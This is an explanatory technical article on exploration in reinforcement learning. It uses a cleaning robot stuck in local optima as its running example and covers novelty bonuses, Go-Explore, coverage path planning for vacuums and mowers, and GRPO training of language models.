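| Draws a random guess for each episode | Assumes treasure in about half of the episodes | Grows as N |

With 50 rows, an agent that moves at random needs more than a quadrillion episodes on average to see inside the chest, while an optimistic agent needs at most 50. The optimistic agent's speed depends on prior knowledge. Osband and colleagues let it know everything in advance except the action labels and the contents of the chest, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar house knows much less.

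The robot faces the same difficulty in the corridor. A step into cell 1 incurs a penalty of 2 if the robot then turns back, and it reveals only empty floor. The step helps by bringing the robot closer to something it does not know.

### Optimistic estimates

The simplest remedy is to start all the estimates at 50 instead of 0. Every episode then either tests one of the four ways of giving up or ends in room B. Giving up returns at most 10, so the robot lowers its estimate for each way of giving up after one test and does not try that way again. It gives up at most four times, once in each place, and cleans the whole house in every other episode. With nine cells, it gives up at most ten times.

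This works only if the initial estimates are high enough. With estimates of 5, the robot would find that cleaning room A gives a reward of 10 and would keep cleaning that room. The designer therefore needs some idea of how large the rewards are.

The R-MAX algorithm builds optimism into its model of the environment. As Miani and colleagues describe it, R-MAX treats poorly visited states as if they gave the best possible reward and keeps the observed rewards elsewhere. A robot using it would plan a route to any place it hardly knew, and would drop the assumption after enough visits. It would also inspect every cupboard in a large house. Osband and colleagues consider such methods reasonably effective when the agent can list all the states, but say that extending them to problems of practical size remains difficult. A neural network also shares parameters between places, so lowering its estimate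 for one dull room can lower its estimates for rooms the robot has never seen.

### Bonuses for novelty

Another approach gives the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar places. In the simplest version, the nth visit to a place earns a bonus of β/√n, where the designer chooses β. With β = 4, the first visit to cell 1 earns a bonus of 4, which is more than the 2 the agent loses by making the trip.

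The bonus then shrinks to 2.8, 2.3 and, on the fourth visit, 2, which is only just enough to offset the trip. If the robot has turned back each time, it now has no reason to return, although it has not seen cell 2. A robot that always turns back, except for a 5 per cent chance of moving on at random, has an 81 per cent chance of using up the bonus without seeing cell 2. A larger β allows more visits but doesn't remove the problem. Miani and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if a bonus fades faster than 1/√n, the method is no longer guaranteed to come close to the best policy, with high probability, after a reasonable amount of experience.

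Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out a related weakness, which is that the agent receives a bonus only after it arrives somewhere, so the bonus encourages it to come back but cannot draw it there for the first time. In the corridor house, the robot still depends on random noise to enter cell 2 and discover the bonus there.

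Designers can also reset the count in every episode, so that the bonus never runs out. If each new place earned 3 per episode, turning back at cells 1, 2 and 3 would give 11, 12 and 13, and reaching room B would give 58. Each step would raise the total, so staying in room A would no longer be locally optimal. But if room B were locked, the robot would walk to the end of the corridor in every episode to collect 13, of which only 4 is reward for its real task, compared with 10 for staying in room A.

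*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best one. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that neither of two widely used per-episode bonuses is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

Counting visits also requires the robot to recognise a place when it returns. A camera rarely records exactly the same image twice, so researchers have developed substitutes for the count. Griesbach and D'Eramo describe one substitute, random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. One has random, fixed parameters, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on the images the robot encounters. The bonus is the prediction error, which becomes small for familiar views and stays large for new ones.

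An agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck watching a screen that always shows new pictures, because the pictures keep producing errors. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. A television in room A could keep the robot there as effectively as the step penalty does.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that this attraction can come from the bonus itself rather than a fault in training. In its example, a machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display that answers button presses with random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it learns nothing by playing with it.

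Viteri and colleagues then work out which policies earn the most bonus. For the visit-count bonus they study, every best policy over 64 or more steps skips the inspection. The same is true for two rewards for unexpected observations, at any discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward for the total information gained about which world the agent is in prevents this mistake if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent gives each some initial probability, and later gains are not discounted. These results apply to policies that maximise the bonus perfectly, so they do not show how often trained agents fail this way.

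Experiments with trained agents have had mixed results. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, tested four kinds of bonus in small grid worlds, including one with four connected rooms. They trained each agent for 40 million frames, using five random seeds. When agents received a simple code for each grid square, those with the visit-count bonus reached the highest return fastest. When agents received images, the same approach did poorly in most of the worlds because the method that grouped images for counting lost important features.

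A bonus for random behaviour worked better with images, but agents sometimes still stayed in one part of the map, even in the world with four rooms. Kayal and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on Atari video games, a standard test for these methods, in which no bonus method outperformed ε-greedy.

### Following one guess for a whole episode

Osband and colleagues propose using randomness differently. Their agent keeps a range of value estimates that are all plausible given its data. Before each episode, it draws one at random and acts as if that estimate were correct until the episode ends.

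In the corridor house, some of these estimates would make room B worth the trip and others would not. If half of them did, the robot would walk there in half of its episodes, whether the corridor had three cells or nine, because it makes one random choice per episode instead of one per cell, as it does when it draws a complete plan. Once the robot has seen room B, the estimates converge. The method fails if they converge too early, because the robot will never visit room B if every plausible estimate makes the room worthless.

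Bootstrap DQN applies the idea to neural networks by training several value networks and following one of them in each episode. Wahab and colleagues compared it with other methods on the deep-sea grid, with all rewards removed to measure exploration alone. With 50 rows, the grid has 1,275 reachable states. All the methods soon visited about 300 of them, but random network distillation and a related bonus method then largely stopped finding new ones. Bootstrap DQN covered grids with 30 and 35 rows within 10,000 episodes, but not larger grids.

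Value Bonuses with Ensemble errors (VBE) covered every grid on which it was tested. It assigns a random value to each action in each state and trains a second network to learn those values from experience. When the agent chooses an action, it adds the network's prediction error to its value estimate as a bonus. Actions the agent has never tried have large errors, so the bonus can lead it to try them.

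The second network estimates a value partly from its own prediction for the next state, so an error at the end of the corridor also affects the predictions for the cells before it. Leaving room A would therefore keep some of its bonus while cell 3 remained unfamiliar. Wahab and colleagues also tried a version that learned each random value separately, but its bonuses appeared to fade too quickly, and it covered less of the grid.

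VBE's advantage was smaller in more complex settings. On six Atari games, with three runs per method, it consistently outperformed Bootstrap DQN, but the two bonus methods matched or beat it in several games. None of the methods did well in *Private Eye*, one of the games that demand the most exploration.

### Returning before exploring

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) attributes the failures of novelty bonuses to two causes, detachment and derailment. In detachment, an agent uses up the bonus along a path, moves on to another area and later has nothing to lead it back to where it left off. In derailment, the agent would benefit from returning to a promising place, but its random exploratory actions throw it off course on the way.

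"Go-Explore: a New Approach for Hard-Exploration Problems" compares exploring with bonuses to searching a house with a flashlight, whose narrow beam moves from one area to another and can lose track of unexplored rooms. The Go-Explore algorithm is more like switching on the lights in one room, then in the adjacent rooms, until the whole house is lit. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the route to each. It repeatedly picks one of these places, returns there without any random actions, explores from there and adds any new places it finds to the archive.

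Suppose the corridor has nine cells, and the robot picks a place at random from its archive, returns to it and then flips a coin at each choice. Once the archive holds all ten places outside room B, the robot reaches room B in about 1 in 10 episodes, compared with 1 in 1,024 when it always starts from room A. Including the episodes needed to fill the archive, it reaches room B in fewer than 60 episodes on average.

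Miani and colleagues' Curious Explorer applies a similar idea to policy gradient methods. In a separate exploration phase, it rewards the agent only for reaching rarely visited states. It then uses the policies from that phase to spread out the starting points for ordinary training. In the corridor house, this would remove the trap. The method only needs to be able to end an episode early and restart from the usual starting state.

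In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm received a reward only when the object was on the correct shelf. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, found no rewards in a billion frames of training. A method with visit-count bonuses also found none, although it grouped the arm's possible situations in the same way as Go-Explore and trained for 50 times as long as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Go-Explore found successful movements for all four shelves, and policies trained on them succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

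Go-Explore depends on how the designer divides the world into places. The archive becomes unmanageable if the division is too fine, and the robot discards progress if it is too coarse. Go-Explore may keep the shortest route to each place, so if the whole corridor counted as one place, the robot would keep the route to cell 1 and lose the route to cell 3. The method also needs a reliable way to return to a saved place. A simulator can restore an earlier situation instantly, but a physical robot has to drive there.

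### Rewards that point away from the goal

Sparse rewards give the agent little guidance, while deceptive rewards guide it the wrong way. The corridor house is deceptive because each of the first three steps lowers the return. The Atari game *Pitfall* has the same feature on a larger scale, with 32 treasures scattered over 255 rooms and small penalties for many actions. Ecoffet and colleagues report that ordinary agents learn to stand still or move back and forth near the start.

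Conti and colleagues found a similar habit in the submarine game *Seaquest*. Agents trained only on reward dived to the bottom, shot fish and never came up for air, which gave a median score of 960. Surfacing means giving up points for a while but allows the game to continue. Agents that also received a bonus for new behaviour learned to surface and scored about 2,330.

Research on deceptive rewards long predates these experiments. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, found that a search for new behaviour that ignored the objective did significantly better on maze and walking tasks than one that pursued it. Conti and colleagues extended this result to large neural networks. They placed a three-sided enclosure in front of a simulated humanoid and rewarded it for distance travelled forwards. In all ten runs, the humanoid trained on reward alone walked into the enclosure and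 stayed there. Humanoids trained with methods that also sought new behaviour found ways around it.

Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, tested a simulated ant-like robot in a maze. The score was minus the robot's final distance from the goal, so the best possible score was 0. Walls blocked the direct route, so the robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it. They ran each method with 20 random seeds.

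| Method | What it keeps during the search | Median final score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method | One policy, trained for reward | −15.87 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | The highest-scoring policies | −15.82 |
| Diversity method with features chosen by experts | Good policies for many final positions | −3.83 |
| Diversity method with learned features | Good policies for many kinds of movement | −3.16 |

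The middle half of the TD3 runs differed by only 0.02, which suggests they got stuck at almost the same distance from the goal. The diversity methods keep policies that behave differently, even if they score badly for now, and some of those policies become starting points for better ones. For the same reason, a policy that takes the robot to cell 3 and then turns back is worth keeping, even though it earns only 4.

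The size of the advantage varied by task. On a walking task without a maze, TD3's median was about 3,275, compared with 5,115 for the best diversity method, and TD3's results varied widely between runs. The diversity methods with learned features also varied considerably between runs and required extra computation. Conti and colleagues found that searching for novelty can hurt performance when there is no trap. Without the enclosure, the method that followed reward alone ended with a higher reward than two of the three novelty methods. The third, which increased its emphasis on novelty only when progress stalled, did about as well as the reward-only method.

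### The cost of exploring with a physical robot

All these remedies require the robot to go to places whose value it does not know, which may take too long for a physical robot. Osband and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested reinforcement learning in simulation, where agents can train for millions or trillions of episodes, while data from real systems are costly. The value-based robot with random noise needed about 168,000 episodes to learn to clean the whole corridor house. At ten minutes per episode, that would take more than three years of uninterrupted cleaning.

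Exploration can also be dangerous. An optimistic robot treats every untested action as excellent, including driving down the stairs. Penalties for damage are an obvious precaution, but they can create the kind of local optimum that exploration is meant to escape. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors and loses reward when it damages itself. At first it is much more likely to get damaged than to find anyone, so it may learn not to explore.

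One option is to explore in a simulator and transfer the resulting policy to the real robot. Ecoffet and colleagues observe in their later paper that this is already the usual practice in robotics, partly for safety. To make the policy robust, they add random disturbances in a second phase of training. But the simulator has to include the unvisited room. A model built only from the robot's records of room A would have no information about room B.

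Demonstrations can supply the missing data without further exploration. If the owner steers the robot to room B once, a value-based learner can correct all four estimates by replaying the trip from the end. Go-Explore's second phase uses the same technique but replaces human demonstrations with routes the algorithm found. A demonstration covers only what the demonstrator thought to show, so the robot learns nothing about the attic if the owner never opens it.

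Designers can also limit where the robot may go. Ecoffet and colleagues note that roboticists often restrict a robot arm's range of motion to make grasping easier to discover, but call this an imperfect workaround. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) describe a more general approach in which the agent maximises reward subject to rules written in formal logic. They give the example of a home-care robot that has to respect private spaces. Such rules can make exploration acceptable by excluding the stairs or a bedroom in advance.

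Rules about where the robot may go can change which policy is best. Staying in room A becomes the best permitted policy if the rules forbid the corridor, but it remains only a local optimum if they allow it. Makarova and Abbas prove only that their algorithm reaches a local optimum among the permitted policies, so a robot using it could obey every rule and still ignore a room it is allowed to enter.

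## What cleaning robots trained by reinforcement learning do

Roboticists call the cleaning robot's task "coverage path planning", or finding a path that covers all the free floor of an enclosed area. They usually measure success by the coverage ratio, the share of the reachable floor that the robot has covered. A robot that cleans one of two equal rooms and then stops has a coverage ratio of 0.5.

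The task is difficult even without learning. *Learning Coverage Paths in Unknown Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jonnarth, Zhao and Felsberg, 2023) notes that finding the best path is NP-hard even when the robot has a complete map, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In an unfamiliar house, the robot must plan while it builds the map, and in general it cannot find the best path.

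They count a point as covered when it is in the robot's field of view and within a set distance. That distance is at most the robot's radius for a mower or a vacuum cleaner, but it is the sensor's range for a robot that only has to look around, which can therefore cover much of a room from the doorway. Results for exploring robots therefore do not apply directly to cleaning robots.

### How designers reward coverage

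Most designers reward the robot for each bit of new floor and subtract something for collisions and for time. Jonnarth and colleagues define the area reward for one time step as

R_area = λ_area × A_new / (2 r v_max Δt)

where A_new is the newly covered area, r the robot's radius, v_max its top speed and Δt the length of the step. The denominator is the largest area the robot can cover in one step, and λ_area, which they set to 1, is the largest possible reward. Each time step also costs 0.1 and each collision costs 10. Their simulated mower has a radius of 15 centimetres and moves at most 13 centimetres per step, so it can cover up to 0.039 square metres and earn up to 0.9 after the time penalty.

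The time penalty works differently here than in the corridor house. There, the robot could end the episode by cleaning room A, so every step into the corridor reduced its return. The simulated mower's episode ends only when it reaches its coverage target or goes 1,000 steps without covering anything new, and it receives a penalty of 0.1 per step whether it moves or not. Driving five metres across finished floor to another room takes about 38 steps and adds a penalty of 3.8, the same as waiting for 38 steps.

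This removes the dip in the return but leaves a plateau. On floor it has already cleaned, the robot earns the same −0.1 whichever way it moves, so the immediate reward doesn't guide it towards the next room. Jonnarth and colleagues also tried a bonus for reaching the coverage target and a penalty for running out of time. Neither changed the result, probably because the robot received them only at the end of an episode.

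The collision penalty can still discourage movement early in training. After 10,000 training iterations, the simulated mower steered sharply and constantly, presumably to avoid hitting anything. By 100,000 iterations, it could cover all but small patches of an empty area. Training ran for eight million iterations and began with simple maps, so the mower did not have to discover distant rooms while learning to steer.

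### Low coverage and local optima

Low coverage alone does not show that a robot is stuck in a local optimum. Suppose a designer trains a robot in several four-room layouts and then tests it in a new one. The robot covers only a quarter of the floor, less than a robot moving at random would cover. It might have learned to visit every room in the training layouts but failed to find the doors in the new one, which would be poor generalization. Or it might have neglected rooms during training too, which would fit a local optimum.

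The coverage ratio is also different from the return. A robot that loses reward for collisions or time can cover less floor than one that moves randomly and still earn a higher return. To show that the robot had converged to a locally optimal policy, someone would have to measure its return in the training layouts and find a distant policy that earned more there.

Value-based learning does not always leave a robot in one part of the floor. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Coverage Path Planning with Implicit Cellular Decomposition*, Heydari, Saha and Ganapathy (2021) trained robots with DQN, a value-based method that estimates action values with a neural network. They measured the robots' performance in the layout used for training, a 15-by-15 grid with obstacles. Averaged over ten runs, the robots reached the target of 90 per cent coverage and learned to retrace their steps less. During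 training they continued to take a random action 10 per cent of the time. Each new cell earned +1 and each repeated cell −0.5, so a move within a finished room carried the same penalty whether the robot was crossing the room or going back and forth.

### A record of where the robot has been

How much of a house a robot can learn to cover also depends on whether its policy class includes policies that take into account where it has already cleaned. The robot's location was enough to determine the best action in the corridor house because cleaning room A ended the episode, but when a robot keeps working, the best action also depends on what it has already cleaned.

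A robot in a hall with one door on the left and one on the right should go left on its first visit, then go right after cleaning the left-hand room. If it has no memory and sees only the hall, both visits look identical, so it must use the same action probabilities each time. A robot that always goes left never reaches the right-hand room, while one that chooses a door at random eventually reaches both but makes some wasted trips to the room it has already cleaned. The best policy for a robot without memory may therefore be quite random. Such a robot may already be doing as well as its inputs allow, in which case it would need a map rather than more training to improve.

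The map also has to cover enough of the house. Jonnarth and colleagues observe that a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings must choose a direction at random once everything nearby is covered. They give their robot four maps of increasing size and decreasing detail, the largest about 77 metres across. The uncovered part of a half-covered square on a coarse map might be dirty floor or just furniture, so they add a frontier map, which marks unvisited free floor that borders visited floor. A square on the coarse map counts as frontier if it contains at least one such point, so unfinished areas remain visible at every scale.

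Without the frontier map, coverage after 1,500 seconds of mowing fell from 97.8 to 72.6 per cent. In exploration, where the robot only has to see the floor, coverage after 1,000 seconds fell from 93.0 to 80.6 per cent. The reward was the same with and without the map, so a correct reward was not enough when the robot lacked information about where work remained.

After training on the full set of maps, the exploring robot did well in buildings it had not seen before. In a simulated test environment of rooms, it reached 99 per cent coverage in 99 seconds. Three hand-written methods that repeatedly drive to the edge of the explored area took 191 to 211 seconds. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce robots that visit every room, at least when they can see a whole room from inside it.

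### When half the building is finished

A robot with a good map may still receive no reward for using it. Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman (2020), in *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration*, describe an agent that starts in the middle of a very large building and is rewarded only for newly seen area:

reward at time t ∝ A_t − A_{t−1}

where A_t is the total area seen so far. Once the agent has explored one half of the building, it gets no learning signal for walking back to the middle, although the other half lies beyond it. This is the plateau of the corridor house in a realistic building. The return journey earns nothing until its last step, and random actions rarely complete such a journey.

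Their remedy, smooth coverage, continues to pay for places the agent has already seen, but pays less each time:

reward at time t ∝ average of 1/√nᵢ over the regions i in view

where nᵢ is the number of times the agent has observed region i. Suppose the agent has seen the far end of the finished half 100 times and the middle of the building only four times. Looking at the far end again earns 0.1, while looking at the middle earns 0.5. The reward now increases along the way back, and it reaches 1 when the agent sees the other half for the first time.

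Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the two rewards in simulators built from scans of real interiors. They scored each agent against the best of several reference agents that had access to the layout.

| Interiors | Measure | Reward for new area only | Smooth coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, cluttered | Area | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.88 ± 0.02 |
| Small, cluttered | Objects | 0.72 ± 0.00 | 0.76 ± 0.05 |
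| Large | Area | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.58 ± 0.06 |
| Large | Objects | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 0.56 ± 0.05 |

The smoother reward improved all four measures only slightly. In the large buildings, where the missing signal should matter most, the gain of 0.04 is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.06. The agents had also learned to imitate an efficient explorer before reinforcement learning began, which may have helped some of them get past the plateau under either reward. Training episodes in the large buildings lasted only 500 steps of at most 25 centimetres each, so an agent could run out of time before it needed to turn back.

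*An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration* shows the paths of four kinds of agent in a building similar to the corridor house, with a narrow corridor in the middle. Only the agent rewarded for going to rarely visited places crossed the corridor and explored both sides. One building is little evidence of how often this happens, but the same agent also covered the most area on average in the large buildings, with a score of 0.62. An agent rewarded for surprising observations scored 0.32.

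A hand-written rule with no learning, which repeatedly sent the robot to the border between known and unknown space, did better than all the learned agents when the simulator supplied an exact map, scoring 0.75. Its score fell to 0.58 when the map was estimated from the robot's own depth images, while the learned agents performed about as well with either map. The rule will not skip a room that the map shows as unfinished, but it depends on the map being right.

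A smooth coverage reward continues after the whole building is finished, so a robot with no other reward has a reason to keep touring clean rooms. This is not a problem for exploring agents with a fixed time limit, but a household robot needs to stop when the cleaning is done.

### Strips the robot leaves behind

Robots can also miss small areas. Jonnarth and colleagues found that a mower rewarded only for covering new area avoided overlapping its previous path, because overlap lowers the immediate reward. This left thin strips of uncut grass between passes. Going back for a strip later takes many steps and earns little reward.

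They address this with total variation, a measure borrowed from image processing. Let x be the coverage map, with a 1 in each covered cell and a 0 elsewhere. Its total variation is

V(x) = Σ √( |x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}|² + |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}|² )

where the sum runs over all cells. Only cells at the edge of the covered area contribute, so V approximately measures the length of that edge. A hole adds to the edge, and filling the hole removes it. The extra reward depends on how V changes in each step:

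R_TV = −λ_TV × (V now − V one step earlier) / (2 v_max Δt)

The denominator is the most that V can grow in one step, which happens when the robot covers a new strip with an edge on both sides. Jonnarth and colleagues set λ_TV to 1. With that setting, the rewards per step for a mower driving straight at full speed are roughly as follows.

| Where the robot drives | New area | Change in edge | Time | Total |
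|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across open, uncut grass | +1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Alongside a finished strip | +1 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Along a leftover strip a tenth of its width | +0.1 | +1 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Over finished ground | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Without the extra term, mowing the leftover strip would earn nothing after the time penalty, but the term makes it worth more per step than mowing fresh grass. In the experiments, the term raised mowing coverage at 1,500 seconds from 85.1 to 97.8 per cent. Exploration coverage rose only from 91.5 to 93.0 per cent, because a robot that sees several metres in every direction leaves fewer gaps. A second version of the term, which penalised the total edge at every step instead of its change, slightly reduced coverage in both tasks.

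The term lowers the reward for entering a new room. The robot's first pass across the open floor earns no more than driving over floor it has already cleaned, and it earns more only from the second pass on. Jonnarth and colleagues warn that the term must stay smaller than the area reward on average, because otherwise the best policy is to stand still.

Even before that point, an edge penalty that is too large can make ignoring a new room locally optimal, although the penalty prevents another kind of neglect. If λ_TV were 2, the first pass through a new room would earn −1.1 per step, compared with −0.1 for standing still. A square room four metres wide would still be well worth cleaning, because the area reward would be about 410 and the edge penalty about 123. But if the robot tried only short trips into the room, each one would lower its return, as in the corridor house.

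In *RL-Based Coverage Path Planning for Deformable Objects on 3D Surfaces*, Zhang, Ma and Wu (2026) use the same kind of reward to train a simulated robot to wipe curved surfaces with a sponge. The robot moves at a constant speed and chooses only its direction, so it cannot stand still. It covered more area with shorter paths than earlier methods, and a real robot arm then followed the planned paths on the back of a model torso. Because each task involves one connected surface, these results do not show how the method would handle separate rooms.

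### From simulation to a real mower

A policy that covers everything in simulation might still fail on a machine with heavy wheels and delayed controls. Jonnarth, Johansson and Felsberg (2024), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Online Coverage Path Planning*, tested this with a research version of a Husqvarna robotic lawnmower in a 12-by-12-metre indoor arena. The robot was real, but a computer simulated its distance sensor and the obstacles, and cameras tracked its exact position.

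A policy for a robot mower, trained entirely in simulation, took an average of 9.1 minutes to reach 99 per cent coverage in the simulator on six maps not used in training. On the real mower, it took 10.6 minutes when it chose an action every half second, as in training, and 8.3 minutes when it chose one about every 15 milliseconds, as often as the hardware allowed. Choosing more often saved time because the robot could correct its errors sooner.

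Further training on the real mower did not always help. It slowed this policy to 10.9 minutes, possibly because the policy had no information about its recent actions and so could not account for the mower's delayed response. Another policy, which did have that information, got worse at first and then improved slightly, from 10.3 to 10.2 minutes. That training took about eight hours, whereas Jonnarth and colleagues estimate that learning from scratch on the real mower would take weeks or months.

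These results show that a learned policy can keep its coverage when transferred to a physical robot. The experiments did not include many of the difficulties of a real house, such as faulty sensors, uncertainty about the robot's position and moving people. The virtual obstacles also made collisions harmless, so the robot could practise without the risks that limit exploration in a home.

### When leaving floor uncleaned is right

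Leaving a room dirty may be the best policy. If the corridor house had 40 corridor cells, the full trip would earn 9 and staying in room A would earn 10, so the best policy would be to stay.

Heydari and colleagues build this trade-off into the task by treating coverage as an optimal stopping problem, in which the robot decides after every step whether to continue or finish. They look for the policy that takes the fewest steps on average while reaching a target coverage η with at least a chosen probability. This is equivalent to maximising

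P(coverage > η) − λ × (average number of steps)

for a suitable cost per step λ. Let μ stand for what the robot believes about the map, its position and its coverage so far, and let F(μ) be the probability that it has already reached the target. The value of its situation is then

V(μ) = max { F(μ), −λ + average of V(μ′) }

where μ′ is what the robot will believe after one more step. If the first quantity is larger, the robot should stop. Suppose each step costs 0.01 and the robot knows it has not reached its target. If one more room would certainly get it there in 60 steps, going on is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the robot should continue. If the room would take 120 steps, going on is worth −0.2, and the robot should leave the room dirty.

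The coverage target can also make a room unnecessary. Heydari and colleagues set theirs at 90 per cent, so in a home with 100 square metres of floor, a robot can meet the target without entering a bathroom of eight square metres. Cleaning the bathroom would only add steps. An owner who wanted every room cleaned would need a different objective, such as a minimum coverage for each room.

A robot with wrong beliefs may stop when it should continue. Suppose it believes that exploring a closed-off area would take 40 steps, a penalty of 0.4, and give it a 30 per cent chance of reaching the target. Given that belief, it should stop, since 0.3 − 0.4 is negative. If the true chance is 90 per cent, stopping is a mistake, and the robot won't discover this unless it explores the area.

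In practice, Heydari and colleagues cannot calculate F without a model of the house, so they replace it with the reward of +1 for each new cell and −0.5 for each repeated one. They end each episode at the target or at a step limit instead of letting the trained robot choose when to stop. Their experiments therefore show how well robots learn to cover floor efficiently, but not whether they learn to stop at the right time.

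They also tried a hybrid in which the robot follows a fixed zigzag pattern while there is uncovered floor next to it. The learned policy takes over only when the robot is surrounded by finished floor or obstacles and must travel to another area. In three simulated indoor spaces of five by five metres, the hybrid covered 90.6 per cent each time, while the fully learned policy covered between 85.3 and 89.5 per cent. Training the hybrid was also about a hundred times faster. The zigzag rule handles the easy part of the job, so the robot only has to learn how to travel between areas, where the reward gives the least guidance.

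### Household products

There is little evidence that robots sold for home use learn their coverage paths this way. Chuchro (2022), in *Simulating Coverage Path Planning with Roomba*, found little earlier work that applied learning to coverage by robot vacuum cleaners, and compared deep reinforcement learning with the Roomba's built-in algorithm. Manufacturers are interested in the research. Heydari and colleagues worked at LG Electronics, the experiments with the real mower involved the Husqvarna Group, and the 2026 sponge study has an author at Xiaomi's robotics laboratory. But none of these studies reports a consumer product that uses a learned coverage policy.

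A vacuum cleaner that skips a bedroom is weak evidence of a local optimum in reinforcement learning, since the cause could also be a closed door, a faulty map or a flat battery. Heydari and colleagues see a case for learning at home, because a vacuum cleaner usually works in the same household for its whole life and could adapt to it. But a robot that learned this way would gather its data from the rooms it already visits.

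## Whether language models get stuck in the same way

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. Many developers then continue with reinforcement learning, where the model learns from answers it has written itself, as the robot learns from its own trips. The state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer.

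### Learning from checked answers

In mathematics and programming, software can check a model's answer by comparing it with a known answer or by running the code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. Researchers call training on these rewards "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards."

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same problem and compares them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give its formula for the advantage of answer i, which has reward rᵢ:

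Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers and one is correct. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reward then contributes nothing to the update for that problem.

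If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that all K answers in a group fail is (1 − p)ᴷ. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the example of p = 0.1 and 16 answers, where this chance is 0.185, so nearly one group in five provides no learning signal. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that for a rarely solved problem, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is only about K × p. Doubling the number of answers therefore only about doubles that chance.

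The robot faces the same plateau when its only reward is 50 for finishing the whole house. A long solution is like a long corridor, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how the probability of success falls exponentially as the chain of reasoning gets longer. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.5, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, as often as the coin-flipping robot crosses nine cells. The probability that all 16 answers in a group fail is then 98 per cent.

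*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked two versions of GRPO and found that a larger share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated with lower relative performance (−0.86). This doesn't show that the missing training signal held the models back, since a weaker model also fails more problems.

### One attempt and many attempts

The usual measure of success, pass@1, is the probability that a single answer is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. For one problem,

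pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and researchers average this over a set of problems. Pass@k with a large k serves as a rough measure of which problems a model can solve at all.

| Chance that one answer is correct | Chance that all 16 training answers fail | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 92.4% |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 22.6% |

A model can therefore solve a problem in at least one of 256 attempts (pass@256) and still get no signal from it in most training groups.

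The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01, and training changes these to 0.95 and 0. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5 to 47.5 per cent, while average pass@256 falls from about 96 to 50 per cent.

### Sharpening or discovery

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions or only makes existing ones more likely, which is called sharpening. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics problems, and starting models with their trained versions on programming problems and problems with images. The mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The largest k ranged from 128 to 1,024, depending on the test.

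The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of them than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through GRPO training on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 similar ones.

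| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The gain in pass@1 is much larger than the loss in pass@256. Even so, the trained model reached a pass@1 of only 42.5 per cent, while a model that reliably solved every training problem the base model could solve within 256 attempts would have reached 67.2 per cent. The trained model's pass@1 was still rising when training ended, so this gap does not prove that the model was stuck.

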